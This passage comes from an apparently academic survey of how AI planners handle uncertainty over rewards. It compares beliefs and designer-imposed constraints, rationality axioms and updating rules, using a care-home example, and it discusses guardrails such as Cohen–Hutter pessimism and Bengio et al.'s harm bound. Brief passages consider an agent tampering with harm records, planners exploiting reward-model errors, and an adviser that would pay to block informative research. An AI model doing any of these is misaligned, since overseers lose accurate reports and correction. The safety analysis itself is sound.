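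In Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, the agent's belief is its estimate, made separately at each step, of whether the state resembles those in the demonstrations. Where it does not, a penalty imposed by the designer replaces the task reward. They prove that an action outside the demonstrations then has an expected value no higher than that of the closest demonstrated steps. The proof requires that task rewards are never negative, that penalties are never positive, and that the agent classifies each state as either safe or unsafe. If the agent assigns probabilities instead, this bound may fail, so their algorithm has to push the values towards satisfying it during training.

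An agent can also ask about a constraint. Suppose the planner doubts that the floor of 5 on bodily comfort applies to a resident, but the developer has told it to respect the floor until a nurse lifts it. For now it uses the 3/8 mixture, which gives a reported comfort of 5. If the nurse lifts the floor, it can always use plan A and get 10. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that she will, asking raises expected reported comfort by one point, and it should ask if that gain outweighs the use of her time. The planner's belief determines whether it asks, but not what it does before she answers.

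### Pessimism about unknown dangers

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids dangers nobody has specified, whereas the agents discussed so far all need someone to point out the danger, if only by example. The agent assigns probabilities to world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from the agent's actions, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The designer imposes a pessimism level $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent collects the most probable models until they hold more than $\beta$ of the total probability, then looks for the policy with the best worst case across those models.

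Suppose the planner gives a probability of 0.9 to a model that rewards reported comfort and 0.1 to one that rewards bodily comfort. With $\beta = 0.8$, it considers only the first model and chooses plan A. With $\beta = 0.95$, it considers both. Cohen and Hutter's agent does not randomise, so if it has to choose one plan, it picks plan C.

The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a human expert, who then chooses an action for it. It defers when it judges that the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when every policy it could follow has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

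Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The proof imagines a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then, this model predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no evidence can make it less probable relative to the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the working set, and any policy that immediately causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it never breaks the precedent is at least

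$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true world-model and $c$ is the imagined model's prior probability divided by $w$. If $cw$ is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99995$.

The result assumes that the agent's set of world-models includes both the true model and the imagined one, and that real rewards always stay above some positive amount. The computation is intractable except in very simple cases. The designer cannot calculate the guarantee from $\beta$ alone, because it also depends on the prior probability of the true model, and nobody knows which model that is. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action could make that probability quite large.

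The guarantee covers only first occurrences. If a resident in the home has already developed a severe sore, the guarantee does not rule out the planner causing another. The guarantee also applies to welcome events, so the planner may avoid a helpful treatment that nobody has tried.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar working set to check an agent's actions before it takes them. The guardrail's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to theories of how the world works, and each theory implies a chance that a proposed action will cause harm. The designer sets the largest acceptable chance of harm and a number $\alpha$ that controls which theories count. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the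 combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.

Suppose it has three theories about leaving the resident in the armchair.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The sores heal anyway | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| The sores get worse slowly | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| The sores get worse quickly | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average chance of harm is 0.043, so a guardrail that used the average and allowed up to 0.1 would approve the plan. With $\alpha = 0.05$, Bengio and colleagues' guardrail keeps the first two theories, uses the higher of their two chances of harm, 0.20, and rejects the plan. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it keeps all three theories and puts the chance of harm at 0.90.

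They prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance in the working set. If the true theory had a prior probability of 0.2, the bound could fail with a probability of up to about 5% when $\alpha$ is 0.01, and up to about 25% when $\alpha$ is 0.05. The observations do not have to be independent, but the true theory must be on the list and the guardrail must calculate its probabilities correctly. If the observations are independent, a second result needs no $\alpha$. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of probability and harm gives a safe upper bound, though the result does not specify how much data is enough.

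Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options and died if a reward was too high. When $\alpha$ was near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was near one, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. Values in between worked about as well as using the average. The limit applied to each action separately, so an agent that took 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of death, would die about 93% of the time.

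The guardrail can also help when an agent might interfere with the records of harm. The theories "the resident is harmed" and "the notes record harm" predict the same data while the notes are accurate. If the notes fail, the evidence starts to favour the second theory, even though the first is what matters. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories very probably stay in the working set until the first failure, so the agent could avoid causing it. The guardrail does not help if the nurses' notes have left out sores from the beginning.

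### Separating belief from caution

The main objection to two-part accounts is that nobody can separate belief from caution by observing behaviour alone. Suppose Ann and Bob both bet on an urn of black and white balls. Ann guards against every possible proportion, and Bob only against proportions of black between a quarter and three quarters. Bob may have a more specific belief about the urn, or he may just be less cautious. Hill argues in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* that one cannot distinguish these explanations using the maximin model with a fixed set.

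The same problem arises with Cohen and Hutter's agent. A planner that gives bodily comfort a probability of 0.1 and has a $\beta$ of 0.95 chooses plan C, and so does a planner that gives it a probability of 0.3 and has a $\beta$ of 0.8.

One reply is to give Ann and Bob the same facts about an urn, so that any remaining difference in their working sets must come from their attitudes. Gajdos and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, Ann is more averse to imprecise information than Bob exactly when her working set contains his for every set of facts. This comparison works even if Ann and Bob differ in their attitudes to ordinary risk, but it assumes that both believe exactly what the experimenter told them. That is plausible for an urn, but much less so for an agent that has learned its candidate rewards from years of ambiguous data.

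Hill replies by varying the stakes. If Ann and Bob make the same choices when the stakes are low, but Ann becomes cautious sooner as the stakes rise, they may share a confidence ranking and differ only in their cautiousness coefficients. Hill proves that a full pattern of choices uniquely determines the ranking, and also the coefficient once the scale of utility is fixed.

The proof works partly because the ranking includes only sets that the person uses at some level of stakes. So if Ann always considers every proportion and Bob always considers only the middle half, the model gives them different beliefs, even if they really differ only in caution. The theorem also takes the measure of stakes as given, but Hill drops this assumption in later work.

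The smooth ambiguity model, a popular rival, represents belief by exact probabilities over the possible distributions, and caution by a curve that makes low expected values count for more. The formula that Hahami and colleagues derived for reward models has this form, with their $\beta$ controlling the caution. Hill objects that experts must supply exact probabilities even when they have no confidence in any, and that the model then treats those numbers as if the experts were sure of them. Hill would have experts rank their judgements by confidence, without saying how much more confident they are in one than another, and have policy makers choose the cautiousness coefficient.

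If the agent is artificial, a developer can read $\beta$ directly from the program instead of relying on behaviour alone, which distinguishes the two planners that both chose plan C. This works only if the designer kept caution out of the beliefs. A designer who wanted a careful planner could have left $\beta$ at 0.8 and raised the prior probability of bodily comfort from 0.1 to 0.3, and the program would store that choice as a belief.

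## Which standards of rationality apply under each reading

Even if a program stores belief and caution separately, its caution may still be irrational. The usual test is whether its choices satisfy John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for consistent choice between lotteries. An agent that satisfies them chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function, which neither a maximin planner nor a constrained planner does.

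Both planners break the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not reverse a preference between them. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Both tosses give chocolate on tails, so they differ only on heads.

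### Two reversals in the care home

The maximin planner prefers plan C to plan B. Suppose it has to toss a coin. Tails leads to plan A, and heads leads to whichever of B and C it picks.

| Option | Reported comfort | Bodily comfort | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Half B, half A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Half C, half A | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The planner now prefers B to C. Plan A does well on reported comfort, where B is weak, so the two offset each other's weaknesses. C has no weakness for A to offset, and A lowers C's bodily score.

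The constrained planner also reverses its preference. Suppose it maximises reported comfort, but ranks every option with bodily comfort of at least 5 above every option that falls short. It prefers B to C, because C's bodily comfort is only 4. But an equal mixture of B and C gives reported comfort of 3 and bodily comfort of 6, so it meets the floor and beats B, whose reported comfort is only 2. The third option here is B itself, and mixing B with B changes nothing, so the axiom requires the planner to prefer B to the mixture.

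No single reward function could produce either reversal. If C is worth more than B under some reward function, then an even mix of C and A is worth more than an even mix of B and A, by half the original difference.

### A second axiom that constraints break

Bowling and colleagues give a small constrained problem that violates two axioms. An agent acts twice, going left (L) or right (R) each time. It maximises the average of $r_1$ while keeping the average of $r_2$ at 0 or above.

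| History | Total $r_1$ | Total $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even chance of RL and RR averages 0.5 on $r_1$ and 0 on $r_2$, so it meets the constraint. LL fails the constraint and therefore ranks lower. If the agent mixes each of these options equally with RR, the first mixture averages 0.25 on $r_1$ and the LL mixture averages 0.5. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the LL mixture ranks higher. The ranking reverses because the constraint applies to averages, so adding a safe option can bring an unacceptable one within the limit (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*).

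The second axiom, continuity, requires that for any three options ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Here the best option is an even chance of RL and RR, and the middle option is an even chance of LR and RR, which averages 0 on both rewards. Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option and say that it fails the constraint, but RR has an $r_2$ of 1 in their own table. The argument works if LR is the worst option instead. Any chance of LR pulls the average of $r_2$ below 0, so every mixture that includes LR ranks below the middle option. With no chance of LR, the agent has the best option, which ranks above the middle one, so no mixture is exactly as good as the middle option.

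The care-home floor also violates continuity. The 3/8 mixture of A and B beats B, and B beats C, but adding any amount of C to the 3/8 mixture takes bodily comfort below 5. The maximin rule satisfies continuity because a policy's worst expected score never jumps when the probabilities change slightly.

The developer can restore continuity by replacing the floor with a penalty, such as 10 points for each point that average bodily comfort falls below 5. A mixture of 8/11 the 3/8 policy and 3/11 C then ranks equal to B. Independence still fails because the penalty applies to an average. To satisfy independence, the developer has to penalise or forbid individual results. The table compares five rules, treating each plan's scores as its actual results.

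| Rule | Policy chosen | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over the two rewards | A with probability 3/8, otherwise B | Fails | Holds |
| Floor of 5 on average bodily comfort | A with probability 3/8, otherwise B | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty of 10 per point of average shortfall | A with probability 3/8, otherwise B | Fails | Holds |
| Minimise the chance of bodily comfort below 4, then maximise reported comfort | C | Holds | Fails |
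| Maximise reported comfort, minus 100 whenever bodily comfort is below 4 | C | Holds | Holds |

The last rule is an ordinary reward function, and a planner that follows it never leaves the resident in the chair. So a developer can build a cautious planner that meets both axioms, but must assign a numerical value to the harm.

### Whose preferences the axioms apply to

Bowling and colleagues set out to settle the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that maximising expected cumulative reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. They prove that a reward function can represent a ranking of possible histories exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are completeness (the ranking covers every pair of options), transitivity (it contains no cycles), independence and continuity. The fifth requires that adding the same first step to two histories scales the strength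 of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The result has two versions: in the first, the agent that maximises the reward also holds the preferences, and in the second, a designer holds them. The designer, who may observe things that the agent can't, ranks the possible streams of the designer's own observations and sends the agent rewards that reflect the ranking. The axioms then apply to the designer's preferences, and the agent only has to accumulate the rewards.

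If the care-home set represents the planner's beliefs, the planner is ranking plans in light of what it knows, so any charge of irrationality applies to the planner. If the set is a developer's rule, the planner may follow it perfectly, and the developer has to defend any inconsistency in it. Similarly, a nurse who follows a badly written protocol has not reasoned badly about what patients need.

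The author might reject the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) warn that writing down a reward function forces the designer's goal to obey all five axioms, which may not always be appropriate. They particularly doubt completeness, because values such as happiness and justice may have no common measure. This is a reason to avoid a single reward, but a weaker reason to choose a floor, because a floor still settles hard comparisons by ranking every plan that meets it above every plan that does not.

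Hamidi and Deacon argue from biology that some goals are limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise. An animal's temperature and acidity have lethal limits, and gathering food while keeping the risk to survival within a budget is a constrained problem. They conclude that no single reward can represent such a goal. Their conclusion holds for a budget on average risk. But a lethal limit applies to what actually happens to the animal, and a large penalty for death would enforce that limit without violating the independence axiom.

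The developer might also accept the axioms and use a constraint as a tool. Suppose the developer would, on reflection, value the two kinds of comfort equally and rank policies by their expected total, but cannot yet put that exchange rate into a number. In one in ten homes, residents are so frail that plan A brings bodily comfort down to −50. A planner convinced that reported comfort is the right reward always uses A. A's total comfort is 10 in ordinary homes and −40 in homes with frail residents, so it averages 5.

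With a floor of 5 on bodily comfort, the planner uses the 3/8 mixture in ordinary homes, for a total of 10. In homes with frail residents, it uses C three times in four and B otherwise, for a total of 8.5. The average is 9.85. Maximising the total directly would give 10 in every home, but the developer would first need to know the exchange rate. So a developer whose own preferences satisfy independence can have good reason to install a planner whose choices violate it.

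### The case against ambiguity aversion

Under the belief reading, justifying the planner requires defending ambiguity aversion, the preference for known over unknown probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty*, AI alignment researcher Nate Soares argues against the worst-case rule that usually expresses this preference. One of his objections is that the rule isn't cautious. In his Game of Drawers, a player must choose a drawer without knowing which of two boxes they face.

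| | Risky drawer | Safe drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average: $3) | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average: $5) | Win $10 |

A player who has no probabilities for the boxes and values money linearly compares the drawers by their worst average payoff across the boxes. This is $3 for the risky drawer and $2 for the safe one, so the player chooses the risky drawer and loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred. Under this rule, the player is cautious about which box it is but not about risks with known odds. The care-home planner similarly accepts a 3/8 chance of leaving the resident in the chair.

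Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. He would take a sure $100 over rolling a thousand-sided die that loses him $898 if it lands on 1 and pays $101 otherwise, even though the die pays slightly more on average. If the numbers were utilities, he would choose the die, because a utility already includes everything that makes a loss bad. This advice suits someone who knows the utilities, but the planner does not know which reward is right, so someone would first have to decide how bad a low bodily score is compared with a low reported score.

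Soares also objects that the worst-case rule makes an agent treat one arbitrary part of its uncertainty as if an opponent controlled it, however favourable the environment actually is. If a tennis match is over and you have a complicated logical sentence that is true only if Anabel won, you might think that your probability that she won should be 0 or 1 without knowing which. Soares points out that the rule would then make you refuse a bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in your favour.

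This objection can be partly answered, because the agent can toss a coin to decide which side to back, as with the Ellsberg urn. The maximin rule then recommends the bet, provided the agent will act on the result. The objection still applies if the bookmaker offers a bet on only one player.

The division of uncertainty is also less arbitrary for the planner than for the tennis gambler. Records can show how often turning a resident prevents sores, but nothing in the training data distinguishes the two rewards. This difference is a reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, but it isn't enough to justify assuming the worst about the rewards.

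*Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?*, a paper in *Philosophers' Imprint*, challenges what it identifies as the central practical motive for using imprecise probabilities in decisions, the idea that ambiguity aversion is sometimes desirable. This leaves part of the belief reading intact, because a planner could still hold an imprecise belief when its evidence supports nothing more precise. But if the challenge succeeds, that belief would need some other justification for guiding a resident's care, where good decisions are what matter.

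### Sunk costs and misplaced habits

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analyzed. They argue that ambiguity aversion fails this test once a person makes several choices in a row.

In their main example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent can pay 3 for a ticket that pays 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, bets on black or red to win 10. A maximin agent that keeps to its original plan buys the ticket and bets on red. It then wins 10 if the ball is either red or yellow, which has a probability of two in three, so the plan is worth about 3.67 after paying for the ticket. If the ticket costs 3.50,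 the plan is worth only 3.17, so the agent skips the ticket and bets on black, which is worth 3.33.

When the agent bets, the two cases differ only in money already spent and a ticket that can no longer win, yet it bets on red in one and black in the other. Economics students learn to ignore such sunk costs, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational agent would be embarrassed by the choice. A defender could reply that the bet on red completes a hedge and has nothing to do with the price, but this hedge protects against uncertainty about yellow balls, and the agent now knows the ball is not yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that ambiguity-averse agents who do not keep to their plans may do plainly worse or refuse free information.

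They explain people's behaviour in the Ellsberg experiment as a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, anyone who offers you a bet may know more than you do or be able to change the odds, so it makes sense to be suspicious. In a laboratory nobody is rigging the urn, so the same suspicion is a mistake. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of the people who could correctly combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it.

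That is consistent with ambiguity-averse choices being mistakes, though it does not prove that all of them are. In their 2009 *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein also concede that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. Advising the planner to assign a probability to each reward therefore does not help it find the right probabilities.

### A reply that keeps independence

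In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) defends imprecise belief against this critique but concedes much of the case against ambiguity aversion. In his view, an agent with an imprecise belief should prefer one option to another only when every distribution in its set favours the first, and should otherwise suspend judgement. This rule gives up completeness but keeps independence.

The agent still has to choose, and Nehring thinks it should avoid choosing arbitrarily. He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager. Blaise can live a secular life, worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does, or he can follow one of many rival faiths, worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if a different god does, and −1 if none does. He knows nothing that favours one faith over another. If he picks one of $m$ faiths at random and some god exists, his expected value is $-11 + 20/m$. With more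 than twenty faiths, that is worse than −10, so a random faith is worse than a secular life whether or not a god exists. Picking a particular faith would mean treating it as more likely than its rivals for no reason. Nehring concludes that Blaise should live a secular life.

The argument depends on the other faiths being available, so it would no longer apply if the state permitted only one. Nehring accepts this and gives up choice consistency, which requires that an agent's choice stay the same when options it did not choose are removed.

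An earlier rule of his shows what this would mean for the care home. For each candidate reward, the rule rescales the scores so that the worst sensible option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then maximises the lowest rescaled score. If the planner has no idea which reward is right, it uses A and B equally often. If only B and C are available, it mixes them equally, and it still does so when a coin toss adds a chance of plan A to both options, so the reversal under maximin disappears. Doubling all the reported scores has no effect, because the rule rescales each reward separately.

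The drawback appears when the set of options changes. Suppose the home adds an even stricter routine that scores 0 on reported comfort and 9 on bodily comfort. The planner never uses it, but its presence changes both scales, and the probability of A falls from 1/2 to about 0.41. A resident's family might find that hard to accept. Nehring expects this particular rule to prove too simple.

He calls ambiguity aversion "semi-rational". An agent becomes ambiguity-averse if it insists on choice consistency and gives up independence instead. For complete ignorance, he shows that a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking beyond the worst case is the only rule that satisfies choice consistency and a few other conditions. One of these is that describing the same situation in more detail must not change the choice.

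That condition is a problem for the two-part account of Gajdos and colleagues, which shrinks the set of probabilities towards its centre. With two candidates and no information, the centre gives each a probability of 1/2, and plans A and B tie. If "reported comfort" is split into "smiles" and "survey answers", which score every plan identically, the centre gives each of the three candidates 1/3. Reported comfort then has 2/3 in total, so a planner that uses only the centre chooses A for the resident just because one reward is listed twice. The split would not change the choice under maximin over the whole set.

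### Opponents and limited reasoners

The critics agree that worst-case thinking is sometimes useful. Soares says he will be as defensive as anyone when he faces an opponent, and that the rule may be a good heuristic for people, who tend to be overconfident and rarely know their own utilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who suggests that investors are not cautious enough when the other side knows more, and too cautious when both sides are equally ignorant.

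A care home has no malicious opponent, but the planner's own search can have a similar effect. A program that searches thousands of plans for the highest score tends to find plans whose scores are too high by mistake. Language models trained against reward models do this too, as the ensemble experiments showed. A planner that treated these errors as a random sample of all errors would therefore be overconfident. This is a stronger reason for pessimism about scores that the search can exploit than for pessimism about which of two well-measured kinds of comfort the developer had in mind.

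The planner can also be excused for using maximin if it cannot work out a sensible probability in the time available, but it should stop using maximin once it can.

### When a designer imposes the caution

Some of these arguments do not apply if the caution comes from a developer's rule. Soares objects that a worst-case agent is certain that nature is against it, but a planner with a floor on bodily comfort needs no such belief, since the floor applies whatever probabilities the planner assigns to the two rewards. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain ambiguity aversion as a misplaced habit, but this planner has no habit of suspicion. The planner also does not have to show that its evidence is too poor for exact probabilities.

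Other arguments still apply under the constraint reading, but as criticisms of the developer. In the Game of Drawers, a designer who requires an average of at least $3 if the player faces box 1 forces the player to open the risky drawer, just as the maximin rule does. If the designer wanted to prevent large losses, the mistake was to constrain the average. The developer can also be accused of arbitrariness for choosing to protect bodily comfort and not, say, the resident's privacy.

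Soares also asks anyone who follows the worst-case rule, "Why ain't you rich?" A constrained planner can be defended on the grounds that getting rich was not its job. But the developer can't offer that defense to residents who would have been happier under plan A, and has to show that the protection was worth what they lost.

The test of regret that Al-Najjar and Weinstein use also makes more sense here. A planning program cannot feel embarrassed by its choices, but a developer can look at the two care-home reversals and decide whether to keep the rule. A developer who only wanted to stop the planner from leaving residents in the chair might well switch to a penalty on individual results. Another might accept the reversals and keep the floor on the average because families can understand and challenge it.

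## How the set should change when evidence arrives

Families can rely on a floor partly because it stays in place when the planner revises its beliefs about the goal. Suppose strong evidence convinces the planner that bodily comfort was never part of the developer's goal. If the set is a belief, the planner drops bodily comfort from it and always uses plan A. If the developer instead requires bodily comfort of at least 5, the planner keeps using A with probability 3/8 and B otherwise until someone with authority removes the floor.

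| Response to the evidence | Value if the evidence is right | Value if it is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Drop bodily comfort and use A | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the floor and the 3/8 mixture | 5 | 5 |

With the floor, the planner scores 5 points lower when the evidence is right and 5 points higher when it is wrong, so on average it does better without the floor if such evidence is right more than half the time. The floor makes more sense if the developer doubts that the evidence is that reliable, or if one mistake, such as trusting notes that never mention sores, would affect many residents.

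### What an answer is worth

Suppose the planner can lose 1 point to ask the developer which reward is right, and the answer is certain to be true. If the set is a belief, the planner will then use A for 10 points or B for 8, so asking guarantees it at least 7 after losing the point, compared with 5 if it doesn't ask. A planner with a fixed floor would use the same mixture whatever the answer, so it gains nothing by asking.

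Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the general principle, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses:

$$\sum_{E} p(E) \, \max_f \, \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\geq\; \max_f \, \mathbb{E}[f],$$

where $f$ ranges over the available actions and $E$ over the things the agent might learn. The agent can always ignore what it learns, so information cannot hurt it. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and that asking changes neither its options nor its preferences. Neth points out that the theorem can fail for agents with imprecise beliefs.

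### Evidence that changes nothing

Most evidence only makes one reward more likely. The most common way to update a credal set is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in it. If the evidence is $L$ times likelier when reported comfort is the right reward, a distribution that gave reported comfort probability $q$ now gives it

$$q' = \frac{Lq}{Lq + 1 - q}.$$

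With $L = 99$, an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes one from about 0.92 to 0.999. The planner stops using the 3/8 mixture and chooses A, which is now worth at least 9.17.

The same evidence leaves a vacuous credal set unchanged, which theorists call inertia. A probability of 0 stays at 0, a probability of 1 stays at 1, and every value in between is the updated version of some other value. For example, 0.01 becomes 0.5. Removing the two extremes doesn't help, because the remaining values, once updated, still cover everything between 0 and 1. However many such reports arrive, the planner keeps using the 3/8 mixture, just as it would with a floor of 5. Only evidence that is impossible under one of the rewards can change the set, and it leaves only certainty in the other reward.

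A smaller credal set can change in response to evidence, but its lower end determines how much evidence the planner needs to switch to A. If the lowest probability of reported comfort is 0.1, the evidence must be more than 9 times likelier under reported comfort. If the lowest probability is 0.01, that ratio must exceed 99, and if it is one in a million, the ratio must exceed 999,999. A developer who lowers this end to widen the interval for safety therefore also increases the evidence needed for the planner to switch.

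Inertia can also make asking pointless. Suppose the planner asks a nurse which plan to use, and she picks the wrong one a tenth of the time, whichever reward is right. Following her answer scores 9.2 on average if reported comfort is right and 7.2 if bodily comfort is right, so it guarantees an average of at least 7.2. But her answer is only nine times as likely under one reward as under the other, so it leaves a vacuous credal set unchanged. A planner that reconsiders after hearing her therefore goes back to the 3/8 mixture, which guarantees only 5. If the planner can foresee this, it has no reason to ask her.

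### Discarding distributions that predicted badly

One way to avoid inertia is to discard some of the distributions before applying Bayes' rule. The maximum-likelihood rule keeps only those that gave the evidence the highest probability. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, treats this rule and prior-by-prior updating as opposite extremes and proposes a family of rules between them. If $C$ is the credal set and $C^*$ is the part of it that the maximum-likelihood rule would keep, the agent applies Bayes' rule to

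$$C_\alpha = \alpha C^* + (1-\alpha) C,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how willing the agent is to discard distributions.

In *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, Hill (2019) instead has the agent discard every distribution that gave the evidence a probability below a cut-off, then apply Bayes' rule to the rest.

The table shows what each rule does when the planner starts completely ignorant. The strong evidence has a probability of 0.99 if reported comfort is the right reward and 0.01 if bodily comfort is. For the weak evidence, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. The intervals are for the probability that reported comfort is the right reward.

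| Updating rule | After strong evidence | After weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 0 to 1, use the mixture | 0 to 1, use the mixture |
| Maximum likelihood | 1, use A | 1, use A |
| Cheng's rule with $\alpha = 1/4$ | 0.97 to 1, use A | 0.26 to 1, use the mixture |
| Hill's rule with a cut-off of 0.1 | 0.91 to 1, use A | 0 to 1, use the mixture |

The maximum-likelihood rule is dangerous here because one barely informative report makes the planner certain. Cheng's rule is more moderate, but if $\alpha$ is fixed, it discards the same distributions after weak evidence as after strong. Cheng also considers letting $\alpha$ depend on what the agent has learned.

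Hill's cut-off does distinguish strong evidence from weak. But any long record of observations has a tiny probability under every hypothesis, so a fixed cut-off of 0.1 would eventually discard them all. Hill suggests that comparing likelihood ratios would be more reasonable than using one cut-off for all evidence.

Hill's full rule applies to the nested sets in his decision model. Larger sets stand for greater confidence and have lower cut-offs. If no distribution in a set passes, the agent gives up the beliefs specific to that confidence level and relies on those it holds more confidently. In his example, you believe that a coin is fair and that its bias never changes, and then you see 75 heads in 100 tosses. You should conclude that the coin is biased if you were surer that its bias was constant, or that its bias has changed if you were surer that the coin is fair now.

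This could help with misleading evidence. Suppose the nurses praise plan A for months, although the developer expected them to mind the sores. Perhaps bodily comfort doesn't matter to them, or their notes leave out the sores. If the planner is more confident that sores matter than that the notes are complete, it should start to doubt the notes. It can do this only if its hypotheses allow for incomplete notes.

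The evidence does not determine the cut-off. After the strong evidence in the table, the planner uses A if Hill's cut-off is above about 0.02 and the mixture if it is lower. Hill proves that if two people start with the same preferences, the one with lower cut-offs is more ambiguity-averse after learning something. He therefore treats the cut-offs as part of a person's attitude, expressing how strong a conclusion they are willing to draw. In a care-home planner, the developer has to choose the cut-offs, so the planner's apparent response to evidence partly reflects a level of caution that the developer imposed.

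### Keeping to the plan after a lottery

An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its original plan when the time comes. The care-home planner can be inconsistent even if it learns nothing about the goal. Suppose its lottery selects plan A. A's worst case is 0, so a maximin planner would rather draw again if it reevaluates the plan now. It would also want to draw again if the lottery selected B, which guarantees only 2. If it cannot draw again, it replaces either plan with C, and its guarantee falls from the lottery's 5 to C's 4.

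A constrained planner has a similar problem if it applies the floor again after the draw. Only plan B meets the floor on its own, so the planner always ends up with B, and reported comfort is 2 instead of an average of 5.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider solve this problem for maximin agents by requiring the set of distributions to be rectangular. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) explains how to enlarge a set until it is rectangular. The agent adds distributions that combine one member's probabilities for what the agent might learn with other members' updated probabilities after each piece of news. An agent that updates prior by prior will then carry out its plan.

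The evidence the planner receives is the result of the lottery. In the enlarged set, bodily comfort can be the right reward if A comes up and reported comfort if B does. The lottery is then worth only $3/8 \times 0 + 5/8 \times 2 = 1.25$, so the planner chooses C from the start. It is now consistent, but only because the enlarged set allows the lottery's result to affect what the developer meant.

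Enlarging the set can also discard knowledge. In an example by Bastianello and colleagues, experts agree that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has a one-in-three chance of being low, but they cannot say how the remaining probability divides between medium and high. Suppose one policy is worth 10 if sensitivity is medium or high, and another is worth 10 if it is low or high. A maximin adviser prefers the first, whose expected value is at least 6.67, to the second, whose expected value is at least 3.33.

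Suppose research will soon reveal whether sensitivity is high. If it is, the policies are equally good. If it isn't, the first policy could be worth 0, since medium sensitivity may be impossible, but the second is still worth at least 3.33. The adviser switches to the second policy, so free information has lowered the guarantee from 6.67 to 3.33. An adviser who foresaw this would give up some value to stop the research. Neth has this kind of agent in mind, and a developer who wants a planner to listen to nurses has good reason not to build one.

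With the enlarged set, the adviser prefers the second policy from the beginning. But the set now allows the probability of low sensitivity to be anything from 1/9 to 1, although every expert agreed that it was 1/3.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed another solution in 2007, which lets the updated belief depend on the original plan. If the lottery selects A, the planner could keep only the distributions that give reported comfort a probability of at least 1/2. Plan A is then worth at least 5, and no alternative guarantees more, so the planner can carry it out. This preserves the benefit of the lottery. But it is a strange description of belief, because the planner has dropped half its distributions after a draw that provided no information about the goal. It makes more sense as a commitment to carry out the original plan.

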